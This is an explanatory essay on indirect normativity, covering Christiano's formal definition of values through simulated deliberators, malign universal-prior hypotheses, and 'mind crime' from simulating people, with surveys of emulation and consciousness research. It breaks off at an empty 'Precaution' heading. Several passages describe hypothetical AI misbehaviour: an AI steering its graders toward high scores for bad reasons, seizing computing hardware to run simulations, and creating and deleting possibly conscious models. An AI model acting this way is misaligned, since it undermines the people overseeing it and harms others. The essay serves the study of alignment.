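# Malign and morally costly side effects of simulating human deliberation

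## Defining good values by what simulated people would conclude

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving an artificial intelligence good values without writing them down. The designers specify a procedure, typically a long stretch of human reasoning under favourable conditions, and build the AI to pursue whatever that procedure would output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term and gave the approach a chapter in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Indirect normativity* describes the usual case as deferring to what "a rational agent would value under idealized conditions".

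Some versions define good values by what simulated people, the deliberators, would conclude after reasoning that takes place only in simulation. Such a definition can fail if the deliberators reason badly. It can also do damage when they would reason well, because an AI has to work out what they would conclude, and that work has side effects.

The case for defining an AI's values indirectly is that nobody has a list of human values that they would trust a very powerful machine to follow to the letter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on Bostrom's book, presents this as a harder version of an older problem. Programmers once struggled to make computers do things that people can do but cannot describe, such as telling dog breeds apart in photographs. Acting ethically is harder still to program, because people do not even agree that they know how to do it. A fixed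 list would also lock in its writers' opinions, whereas human values have kept changing in response to new evidence and ideas. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of the relevant part of Bostrom's book, compares an AI with indirectly specified values to someone who means to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The helper has a definite aim but must learn more to achieve it.

The best-known early proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to LessWrong's reference entry of the same name, an AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals of themselves. It would then repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, keep the desires that converge, and derive from them its utility function,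 the rule that scores outcomes as better or worse.

An older LessWrong entry on the same idea lists two main problems: human values may not converge, and writing the idea as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Yudkowsky regarded the essay as obsolete almost at once, because it had conflated a process for getting a good AI started with a picture of a nice place to live. Ten years later, Bostrom still counted the idea among the candidates for a first-best solution. But in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), he thought such candidates might prove so hard to implement that cruder schemes deserved attention too. One of these, the "Hail Mary", would have an AI adopt whatever values some other AI elsewhere in the universe holds.

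### Christiano's construction

Coherent extrapolated volition was described in English. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define a goal of this kind mathematically. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. Much of its value lies in its precision, which lets critics identify the exact part they think will fail.

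To begin the construction, researchers choose one person and record high-resolution data about them, for instance by neuroimaging. This produces a very long but finite string of bits.

The next step is to search for a model, H, that explains the recording. The definition searches through possible programs and picks the simplest one that matches the data. It has to favor simplicity because infinitely many programs fit any finite recording, including a lookup table that stores the data and produces gibberish from then on. Such a table needs roughly as many bits as the recording, so as the recording grows, a program that captures how the person's brain works should end up shorter. That program would also work in situations outside the recording, as H needs to. If all goes well, H is an emulation, a model that reproduces the person's brain processes closely enough to behave as they would. No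 existing or foreseeable computer could finish the search, but none has to, because the search only serves to specify which program H is.

The definition places H in an imagined environment, T, with a computer that has no limits on speed, memory or running time. Christiano expects H to be more comfortable there than a prisoner in solitary confinement, who might grow resentful, fall ill and give a spiteful answer. H would probably start by making pleasant surroundings. For company, H would then make copies of themselves, emulate other people, or recover people from simulations of whole worlds like Earth. This community could study ethics for as long as it liked.

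Even if the simulated person is comfortable, other worries about T remain. Someone who can conjure up anything could distract themselves endlessly and never get to the question. Their values might also drift over the centuries. The beginning may be the most awkward part, because one person must design, without help, a society of minds that stays productive and sane, and any mistakes would shape everything that follows.

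Summaries commonly describe the deliberators' final output as a utility function. In *Superintelligence 21*, for example, the virtual human reports "his value function". In the formal version, however, the output is a single number, U, and the AI acts to make U high.

An AI could treat its choices as affecting U even though U is a mathematical constant, fixed by the definition of H and T just as the definition of pi fixes its millionth digit. With unlimited computing power, the deliberators can reconstruct the world in which the AI operates, follow its behaviour there, and return a high number if it behaved well and a low one if it did not. The AI's decision procedure is itself a program, so its decision in the world and its decision in the reconstruction are results of the same calculation. Similarly, two pocket calculators given the same sum must show the same answer, even though they are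 not connected. An AI built on a decision theory that counts this kind of dependence, such as the "updateless" theories under discussion at the time, would therefore treat its own choice as bearing on U.

The arrangement spares the designers the hard question of whether values attach to states of the world, histories, experiences or something nobody has thought of. The deliberators can settle that and reflect their answer in the number they produce. They could even reward the AI for replacing itself with an agent with a quite different design. Christiano considers delegating still more in *Indirect decision theory*, writing that he is "not yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI". But the 2012 construction cannot delegate all of decision theory, because the AI needs some working decision theory before it can respond to U.

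If the AI's choices affect what the deliberators output, the AI might look for choices that lead them to output a high number for bad reasons. As a defence, the program that contains H takes no input from outside, and the deliberators refuse to run the AI, or any other program they do not understand, inside their own world. But they must eventually examine the AI to grade its conduct, which means letting it in. The safety of the scheme then depends on how much they have learned beforehand.

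*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also criticizes the design as a whole, arguing that it only moves the ethical choices into the engineering. Engineers would have to decide whose brain to simulate, how long the deliberation should last, and whether the model should include hunger. One reason to leave hunger out is that hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to suffer also seems to ground the empathy on which ethical beliefs rest. The essay suggests that each of these choices could change the outcome a great deal, and notes that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years but have hardly thought about how long to run a simulation. The outcome may be less sensitive if one set of values is so compelling that nearly any careful thinker would eventually arrive at it, but the essay cautions against betting the future on that. It prefers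 Yudkowsky's version as the more democratic of the two.

The construction partly addresses the worry about hunger, because H is supposed to reproduce the whole person and the deliberators can change their own circumstances. It does not address the choice of person, which someone must make before the deliberation starts. If the chosen person has a flaw they would never notice, it may remain after any amount of reflection.

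*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a response to Christiano on LessWrong, objects to using people at all. It proposes that researchers identify the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealise it by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI. It argues that Christiano formalised only how to hand the problem safely to a group of uploaded humans, and did not extrapolate values. This is accurate, but it was deliberate, because Christiano wanted a definition that people could write before they had solved the philosophy. Both hazards arise because this definition relies on simulated people.

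### Defining, running and predicting a deliberation

The definition of U, the running of the deliberation, and the AI's beliefs about the result are easy to confuse. The definition is a piece of mathematics that could fit in a document. Running the deliberation would mean executing H in T step by step until it outputs a number. The AI's predictor is the part of the AI that forms beliefs about what that number is.

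*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this kind of definition to defining *n* as the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). This definition picks out exactly one number, but nobody will ever count up to it, since the limit alone has about 4 × 10^29 digits. Mathematicians can still use the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, to estimate that roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below the limit is prime. But they can only guess whether *n* is odd or even. A number can therefore be well defined even if nobody ever computes it, and people can be nearly certain of some facts about it while only guessing at others.

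The same is true of U. An AI with U as its goal does not have to run H, so it could start work on weak hardware. It needs only estimates good enough to rank its options, and it can choose the action with the highest expected value of U given its current beliefs. Christiano argues that this would keep the AI from the worst mistakes. People today can reason about what such a deliberation would conclude, and they are confident that it would condemn, say, torturing humans. An AI capable of any reasoning people can do would reach the same conclusion and refrain, long before it could say anything exact about U.

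There is an objection to this argument. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of it, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. They then add a brute-force search for the data to the definition. U stays the same because the definition still picks out the same recording, H and number. But an AI that cannot break the hash can learn nothing about this person from the formula. If it still concludes that torture scores badly, it must be relying on something else, such as knowing that humans wrote the formula and what they hoped it would do.

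The example shows that a definition can be precise without being knowable. This is less damaging than it first looks, because a capable AI could get that other evidence by reading what the designers wrote, watching them and asking them questions. The AI would then have to infer its own values from evidence about the world, and that inference could go wrong in all the usual ways.

Prediction in this sense does not require a simulated person. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which a living human sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year. People outside give a predictor the data from a sensor and ask it for the next bits, which will be whatever the thinker eventually says. If the predictor is good, they get the results of a year's thought without waiting. The deliberation in this set-up really happens and its result eventually arrives,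 whereas in Christiano's construction it may never happen, and the AI has only the prediction to rely on.

### The universal prior

Theorists usually analyse what a very good predictor would believe about U by studying an idealised one. Any predictor that learns by Bayesian reasoning needs a prior, which assigns weights to hypotheses before the data come in. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Later writers call it the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior.

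Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let *x* be a finite string of bits. The universal prior gives *x* the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(p) is the length of *p* in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that only add unread bits to the end of a shorter one.) Two assumptions sit inside the formula. A string earns more weight if a short program produces it, and it earns more weight if many programs do. To predict the next bit after *x*, the predictor compares the weight of *x* followed by a 1 with the weight of *x* followed by a 0.

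Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far, one 100 bits long and one 110 bits long. The shorter has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. If the shorter outputs a 1 next and the longer outputs a 0, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 1,024 in 1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. The ratio of their weights stays the same as long as both fit the data, and the first time they disagree, the data permanently rule one out. But if 1,024 different 110-bit programs fit the data and output a 0, their combined weight equals that of the short program, and the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

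This prior is attractive because it learns quickly. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites this result from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. For example, if a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence, the predictor will make at most a fixed multiple of 1,000 mistakes, though the bound does not limit when they occur.

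Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors, one for each universal computer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that changing the computer alters complexities, and so the number of errors, only by a constant. That constant hardly matters with endless data, but it can matter a lot for a single prediction, because a difference of 10 bits can change a program's weight by a factor of 1,024.

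No machine can compute the universal prior. One argument for this goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computer program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it at every step and write down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor then gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. A predictor based on the universal prior makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program can generate, so it cannot be a computer program.

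Real systems can at most approximate it, for example by cutting off the search for short programs after a set time. Solomonoff still regarded it as a gold standard for induction, and here it stands in for a very powerful predictor whose properties people can still reason about. People disagree about how far conclusions about the ideal apply to machines that someone could build.

The definition of U in Christiano's scheme uses something like a simplicity weighting to choose H from among all the programs that fit the recording. The AI's predictor may also weight hypotheses by simplicity when it forms beliefs about U. A flaw in this weighting could therefore corrupt the AI's goal or its beliefs about that goal.

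### Two hazards

The first hazard is that a predictor designed to work out accurately what certain people would conclude may model them in such detail that the models are conscious, or are for some other reason moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. They might suffer during the deliberation, and the AI might delete them once it had its answer. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for moral harm done by computations inside an AI. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 21* raised this objection to the Hail Mary scheme, arguing that the easiest and most accurate way to model another civilisation would be to simulate its members' minds in full. Christiano's scheme could involve a very large number of simulated people, since it includes copies of the deliberators, companions for them and perhaps whole reconstructed Earths.

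The second hazard is that the prediction could be manipulated. The universal prior gives weight to every program that fits the data, and some short programs compute entire universes in which intelligent beings could arise. Such beings might work out that someone in another universe relies on this prior for an important decision. They could arrange for their universe to output correct predictions until the one that matters, and then output whatever serves their own ends. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed. If one of these hypotheses, called malign hypotheses, dominated an AI's beliefs about U, the AI would pursue values that its designers' deliberators never chose.

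## When predicting a deliberation would create the people who deliberate

A sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), pointed out that an AI told to model its surroundings could therefore create people without anyone intending it. He started with early astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets using cycles and epicycles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers used the laws of gravity to deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. To do so, they had to calculate where Uranus and the other known planets would be from moment to moment, using a simplified but still detailed copy of the solar system.

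An AI that works around humans would look for accurate models to predict what they do, say and want, and even to explain why they talk about the mystery of subjective experience. Yudkowsky suspected that the best such model would be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. A very accurate model of him, asked who it was and whether it was conscious, would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reason he does. The model could be a person without being Yudkowsky himself. He thought such a simulation likely, though not certain, whenever a powerful enough mind modelled a human as accurately as it could and had no particular objection to containing a sentient being. Philosophers disagree about whether any computation can be a moral patient, so the argument matters only to people who give that at least some probability.

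The number of models makes the problem worse. Anyone investigating a question considers and rejects many hypotheses, and an AI might go through trillions. Yudkowsky wrote that if the hypotheses are people, they "die when they are disproven".

He expected the objection that an AI clever enough to build such models would be clever enough to avoid building them. He answered that nobody knows whether a human mind is the simplest that can be sentient. If simpler minds can be sentient too, a fairly immature AI trying to understand its programmers might create one well before it could recognise the problem.

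Six years later, Bostrom described the same danger in *Superintelligence* under the name mind crime. He compared it with an AI filling the world with factories and computers to make paperclips, because in both cases the damage is a by-product of something the AI does for another reason. But mind crime happens inside the AI, where people are not used to looking for harm, because computation normally matters only through its effects outside the computer. Bostrom imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to better understand human psychology, exposes them to stimuli, and destroys them when it has learned what it can, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. The result might be equivalent to genocide, with more victims than any genocide in history.

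He did not claim that creating sentient simulations is always wrong. Much would depend on how they lived. He also gave other reasons an AI might create them, such as to blackmail someone by threatening to mistreat the simulations. An AI predicting a deliberation would need only information, which makes it more like the experimenter with the rats.

### Which kinds of model a deliberation calls for

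Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists four places where an AI might contain conscious beings: its models of humans, its models of civilisations, its subsystems, and its models of itself.

Simulating a human deliberation leads directly to modeling humans. Ordinary tasks can also lead to it, since even following the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant, but a rough idea of human psychology is enough for that. An AI whose goal is U, the number that Christiano's deliberators eventually output, has a reason to understand one particular person as well as it can, because everything it values depends on what that person does.

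The entry's concern about civilisations is that an AI might think in detail about intelligent life on other worlds, perhaps because it suspects that aliens are nearby or that it is running inside a simulation they built. Those reasons are unrelated to deliberation, but Christiano's construction could also lead an AI to model civilisations, because the deliberators may build a society and reconstruct Earths. The AI may need to model that society to predict what it would conclude, and to model the people on a reconstructed Earth to predict what the deliberators would find there. Some of the civilisations it models might also be hostile, which would endanger the AI's beliefs as well as the beings it models.

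An AI could also create conscious models of itself. Even if the AI is not conscious, it might consider redesigning itself, and some of the designs it models might be conscious. Arbital warns that it could run and delete very large numbers of such models. Christiano's scheme adds to this risk in two ways. The deliberators grade the AI by examining it, so to predict their verdict, the AI has to predict what they would find. They might also reward the AI for replacing itself with a different kind of agent, which gives it a reason to explore what other agents would be like.

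The risk from subsystems has the least to do with deliberation, and any advanced AI would run it, whatever its goal. Arbital's example is a program that allocates memory across a group of computers. The most efficient design might happen to be an agent with a model of itself. Such an agent might be conscious without feeling pleasure or pain, in which case replacing it would be less terrible than deleting a suffering person.

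### Reasoning about the deliberation without running it

An AI does not have to run a deliberation to form beliefs about its result. For example, a mathematician can predict, without doing the additions, that a program that adds up the first million odd numbers will output a trillion, because the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n* squared. If an AI could reason about the deliberators in the same way, it would learn their conclusion without creating any of them.

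This works in principle, but an AI might still have to run the deliberation. The shortcut for odd numbers exists because the sum has a simple structure. Nobody knows of a formula that takes a description of a person and gives the opinions they would hold after a century of thought, and there may not be one. Without a shortcut, the AI could find out what the deliberators would say only by going through their reasoning step by step. It might then seize as much computing hardware as it could to run the simulation, which would be a disaster for everyone outside the simulation as well.

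How much of the deliberation the AI would need to simulate depends on the question. Predicting that careful people would condemn torture doesn't require a detailed model of anybody. Predicting which of two future societies they would prefer, when both look decent today, is much harder. A cautious AI could put off such decisions, but an AI that maximizes U will keep finding choices whose value depends on finer and finer details of what the deliberators would think.

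The AI could not run the whole deliberation, because the deliberators have a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and no real machine could reproduce what they do with it. It could run parts, and the first days of the simulated person's reflection would be an obvious choice because so much of what follows depends on them. Anyone simulated in those parts would be a complete person, even though the AI would be using the parts only as samples of the deliberation.

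An AI that could simulate people might choose not to. Bostrom thought that an AI that has to learn its values might avoid mind crime naturally. Even an immature one that made reasonable guesses about its programmers' values would expect that they probably disapproved of mind crime, and would hold off until it knew more. Christiano made a similar argument in the discussion below the Arbital entry, using the example of an AI whose goal was whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would think after a thousand years of reflection. The AI would soon realise that this Yudkowsky would object to a literal simulation of himself, and it could avoid the worst offences without a sophisticated understanding of his views. It could ask humans about doubtful cases or steer clear of them, provided this took little effort compared with the rest of the project. Christiano added that an AI able to overpower humanity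 but unable to reason in this way would be catastrophic for other reasons.

Yudkowsky replied that to avoid mind crime, an AI has to know which computations count, but working that out might already require detailed models of people. He thought an AI could record a great deal of his talk about consciousness and still be confused about how to apply it to computer programs. The entry makes the same point with an example in which people ask an AI to predict what they would say about personhood if they had a thousand years to think about it. The AI is unusually likely to create people while looking for the answer, so nobody can safely ask the question until they already know the answer.

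Christiano's argument seems right about literal simulations. An AI that understands humans at all should be able to tell that they would not want it to run a complete copy of someone for a thousand years and then delete the copy. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for models that leave a lot out, because even a well-meaning AI may not be able to tell whether such a model is a person. Which of them is right therefore depends partly on how much detail the AI needs in its models.

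### Emulations

Arbital's introduction to the topic compares models of people with models of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the aeroplane's shape, mass and engine power. A model engineers can rely on has to simulate the airflow over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. As the predictions improve, the calculation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of the aeroplane flying.

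The most detailed model of a person usually discussed is an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal workings at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

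Nobody is close to emulating a human. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method could yet record more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The nearest attempts covered about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the nervous system in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Complete wiring diagrams showing every synapse existed only for small animals, including the worm and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A human brain sample of similar size contained about 16,000 identified neurons, and researchers had fully checked the reconstructions of only 104.

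The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at that price, a wiring diagram of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion.

In March 2026, Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a complete fruit fly brain that controls a simulated body and produces several behaviours, as Nemitz (2026) reported in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the company plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Both articles rely on announcements by the company's co-founder. Eon took the wiring from electron microscope images, which Zanichelli and colleagues had warned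 contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. A wiring diagram alone therefore leaves much of a brain's behaviour undetermined. A virtual fly that moves like a real one may do so for different reasons, in which case it would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a model of the whole human brain as out of reach for now.

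These limits affect Christiano's proposal because it identifies H from recordings of a living person. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that non-invasive methods such as functional MRI do not capture enough detail for emulation. A long enough recording might make up for the missing detail, but an AI that cannot finish searching for the simplest program that matches the recording will be left with many candidates for H.

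The limits are less reassuring about mind crime, because they describe what neuroscientists can do now, and a future AI may be much better at building models. Arbital also considers it almost certain that a model can be conscious without simulating individual neurons, so an AI might create a conscious mind without ever producing an emulation.

### Sampling, and a million runs

An AI that is uncertain about a person can fill in the unknown details at random, run the resulting model, and repeat this many times. The proportion of runs that end in a particular answer estimates that answer's probability. Engineers already use this kind of sampling, called Monte Carlo methods, for many other systems. One variety, the particle filter, keeps a large set of possible states of a system, moves each one forward in time, and drops those that fit new observations badly. If the states were conscious people,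 dropping them would be the deletion that Yudkowsky feared.

Suppose an AI is predicting how one deliberator would answer one moral question. The available brain data fit 1,000 candidate models of her. Her answer may also depend on things the AI cannot determine in advance, such as the order in which she encounters the arguments, so it runs each model through 1,000 branches, or different courses her reflection might take. This makes a million runs. If each run covers a year of reflection, the AI has simulated a million years of thought. At most one of the candidates matches the real woman exactly, so at least 999,000 of the runs simulate someone who never existed.

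The AI could avoid much of this work by reusing the days that branches have in common. If the branches for each candidate differ only on the last day of the year, it can run the first 364 days once per candidate and then split. It would still have to run a million different final days, so the total is 1,000 × 364 days plus 1,000,000 × 1 day, which is 1,364,000 days or about 3,700 years.

Adding people raises the total further. If a second deliberator also has 1,000 candidate models, and the two influence each other, the AI has a million possible pairs to consider. With 1,000 branches for each pair, one question takes a billion runs with two people in each. These numbers are only illustrative, and a good predictor would concentrate on the most likely combinations, but an AI could still simulate far more people than it is trying to understand. The Arbital entry notes that an AI in a world of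 seven billion people could consider more than seven billion models, since it might consider many possibilities for each person. It puts the possible disaster at orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy so far, though smaller than the loss of humanity's whole future.

### Models that leave things out

A program can handle uncertainty without sampling. To estimate the total of 100 dice, it could roll simulated dice thousands of times and average the results, but it could also multiply the average roll, 3.5, by 100 to get 350. The multiplication accounts for every possible roll without representing any particular one. The Arbital entry suggests that an efficient AI might similarly work with probability distributions over a person's features and never consider one exact human. In the example above, a single calculation would then replace the million runs and might not contain any people.

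Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in 2008, saying that it would be very convenient if true and asking how anyone could know it. A part of a model that its builder labels "abstract" is still a working part of the computation, and the parts may interact in a way that makes the whole sentient. Arbital's more specific version of the worry is that an AI may treat some parts of a mind abstractly but compute the rest in enough detail to produce a person. A calculation that covers a range of possible people may also have enough in common with each of them to be conscious.

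Deliberation may be especially hard to predict with a simplified model. An AI can predict how a crowd will leave a stadium while ignoring nearly everything in people's heads. To predict where someone's moral reflection will end, it can ignore their digestion and perhaps most of their childhood, but it can hardly ignore how they weigh reasons, imagine other people's lives and change their minds. Those abilities are among the ones that make people confident that someone is there. The dice are also easier to predict than a person because they don't affect each other. In a chain of reasoning, each thought depends on the ones before it, so an AI cannot simply average each step separately and add up the results. It may find a way around this, or it may go back to sampling.

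Nobody knows what efficient models inside a very advanced AI would look like, and the Arbital entry lists this as one of the main uncertainties. According to the entry, the most accurate models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them if computing power were unlimited. A superintelligent AI would have vast but not unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how much it would need before its models were people.

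### Language models that imitate individuals

The systems that people use to predict individuals are much cruder than any of this. Researchers give a language model information about a real person and ask it to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) describes more than 1,000 such simulations, each of a different American adult. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for two hours. Participants also answered surveys and took part in behavioural experiments, and returned two weeks later so that the researchers could see how consistently they answered. The researchers gave the language model each participant's interview transcript and survey responses.

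The second visit matters because people do not always give the same answers twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers divide the simulation's accuracy by how accurately the participants reproduce their own earlier answers. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers after two weeks and her simulation predicts 68 per cent of her answers correctly, the simulation scores 0.68 / 0.80, or 85 per cent. The interview-based simulations also scored 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

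*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a harder test, in which researchers built a simulation of each person from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 preregistered studies, they compared the simulations with the real people on 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between a person's response and their simulation's was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The simulations were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information.

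A score of 85 per cent and a correlation of 0.20 can both be true because they measure different things. If 80 per cent of people agree with a statement, a program that always predicts "agree" will be right 80 per cent of the time without distinguishing one person from another. Correlation measures how well the simulation captures differences between people. The two projects also used different questions and different information about the participants, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole gap.

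The results are partly encouraging about mind crime. A language model can often predict a person's answers without anything like a copy of their brain, so useful predictions do not always need detailed simulations. (Whether the language model is itself a moral patient is a separate question.) But these tests ask for brief answers to questions that people can answer today. A long deliberation ends in an opinion that the person does not hold yet, reached through arguments nobody has made, and imitations are least reliable in such unfamiliar situations. An AI trying to predict such an opinion accurately would have a reason to replace the imitation with something closer to the person.

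## Whether simulated deliberators could be harmed, and in what ways

An AI that runs a close model of a deliberator can wrong that model only if the model is a moral patient. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), philosophers generally accept that a being is a moral patient if it can feel pain or have other experiences that are good or bad for it. The reason, according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), is that suffering is against the interests of any being that can feel it, and people owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where possible. Most of the disagreement is about whether a program could feel anything.

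### Whether an emulation could feel anything

The case that an emulation would be conscious rests mainly on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in someone's mind. On this view, pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, complain and try to get away. If something inside an emulation plays that role, a functionalist will conclude that the emulation is in pain. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes a related argument by Tyler Bancroft that brain cells obey the laws of physics, that mathematics can describe their behaviour to any precision, and that a computer can solve the equations. This argument shows at most that a computer could reproduce a brain's activity, which leaves open whether the emulation would experience anything.

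In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an artificial system that works in the same way as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. Suppose that surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Her behaviour stays the same. The surgeons then replace her other neurons one by one, until her whole brain consists of chips. If she has no experiences at the end, they must have disappeared along the way. They might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended all her experience. Or they might have faded. Halfway through, she would see a washed-out pink where she used to see bright red. Yet she would sincerely insist that the red was as bright as ever, because the chips produce the same judgements and words as the neurons did. Chalmers found it hard to believe that an attentive,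 rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concluded that her experience would probably stay the same throughout.

A critic can accept that the woman's experience would fade. She would report no change whether or not it did, so her reports are not evidence either way. The argument also assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does that matters for consciousness, which some theories deny.

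The best-known objection to the idea that a program could be conscious is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers would satisfy a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thought the same of a case much closer to an emulation, in which the man opens and closes water valves connected like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. The usual reply is that any understanding would belong to the whole system and not to the man, who is only one component, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Searle accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but he denied that a simulation has those powers, since a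 simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. The theory equates consciousness with the degree to which a physical system's parts affect one another as a unified whole, beyond what the parts do separately. On this view, consciousness depends on the hardware, whatever program it runs. In a conventional processor, each component affects only a few others at a time, so the processor would have little or no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain. A chip whose physical circuits copied the brain's wiring might be highly conscious.

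More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth has defended a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Seth argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is, the way a program can be separated from the computer that runs it, because a neuron's signalling is inseparable from its metabolism and from the work of keeping a body alive. A simulation of metabolism keeps nothing alive, so on this view it may not produce consciousness. Chomanski describes a more specific suggestion by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a conscious emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect.

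None of these views has majority support. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, cite a 2020 survey in which 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any other view. They also surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median participant gave an 88 per cent probability that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, compared with 70 per cent for machine learning systems. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so academics in general would probably give a figure lower than 88 per cent.

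Building an emulation might not settle whether it is conscious. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and former computational neuroscientist, suggested in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers may need to create a human emulation and ask whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation of someone who believes she is conscious will say she is, even if Searle or Seth is right. Similarly, one respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation will, by definition, be enthusiastic too.

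### Models coarser than an emulation

If Searle, Tononi or Seth is right, a program on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, or almost nothing, whether it simulated every neuron or only a handful of character traits. Only functionalists have a reason to ask how detailed a model must be to be conscious, and they can't work out the answer from functionalism alone. If consciousness depends on exactly how individual neurons interact, a model that leaves out the neurons will lack it. But consciousness may depend only on something broader, such as an arrangement that makes information available to many mental processes at once, and a model could have that without simulating any neurons. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle which of these is right, because it covers only replacements that preserve what each neuron does.

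A coarse model might be conscious and still unable to suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed as necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself that makes it experience its states as its own. Some of those states must be negative. The system must also experience them as simply real, without recognising them as representations, which Metzinger calls transparency. An emulation of an ordinary person, if it is conscious, would meet the other three conditions because the person does. But an AI that records in a simpler model that a certain argument would upset a deliberator may only be storing a fact about her. The paper also points out that a conscious being that cannot suffer might still be able to flourish, and might deserve moral consideration for that reason.

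Inaccurate models could also be worse off than accurate ones. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of brains. Emma begins as an incoherent average of the scans. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years to become coherent. An AI that fits models to incomplete data about a deliberator's brain could create many such minds before producing an accurate one. It would learn little from them about the deliberator's moral views and would probably discard them quickly, but some might suffer first. Sandberg expects that early scans of human brains could produce brain-damaged emulations, and thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them.

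### Precaution

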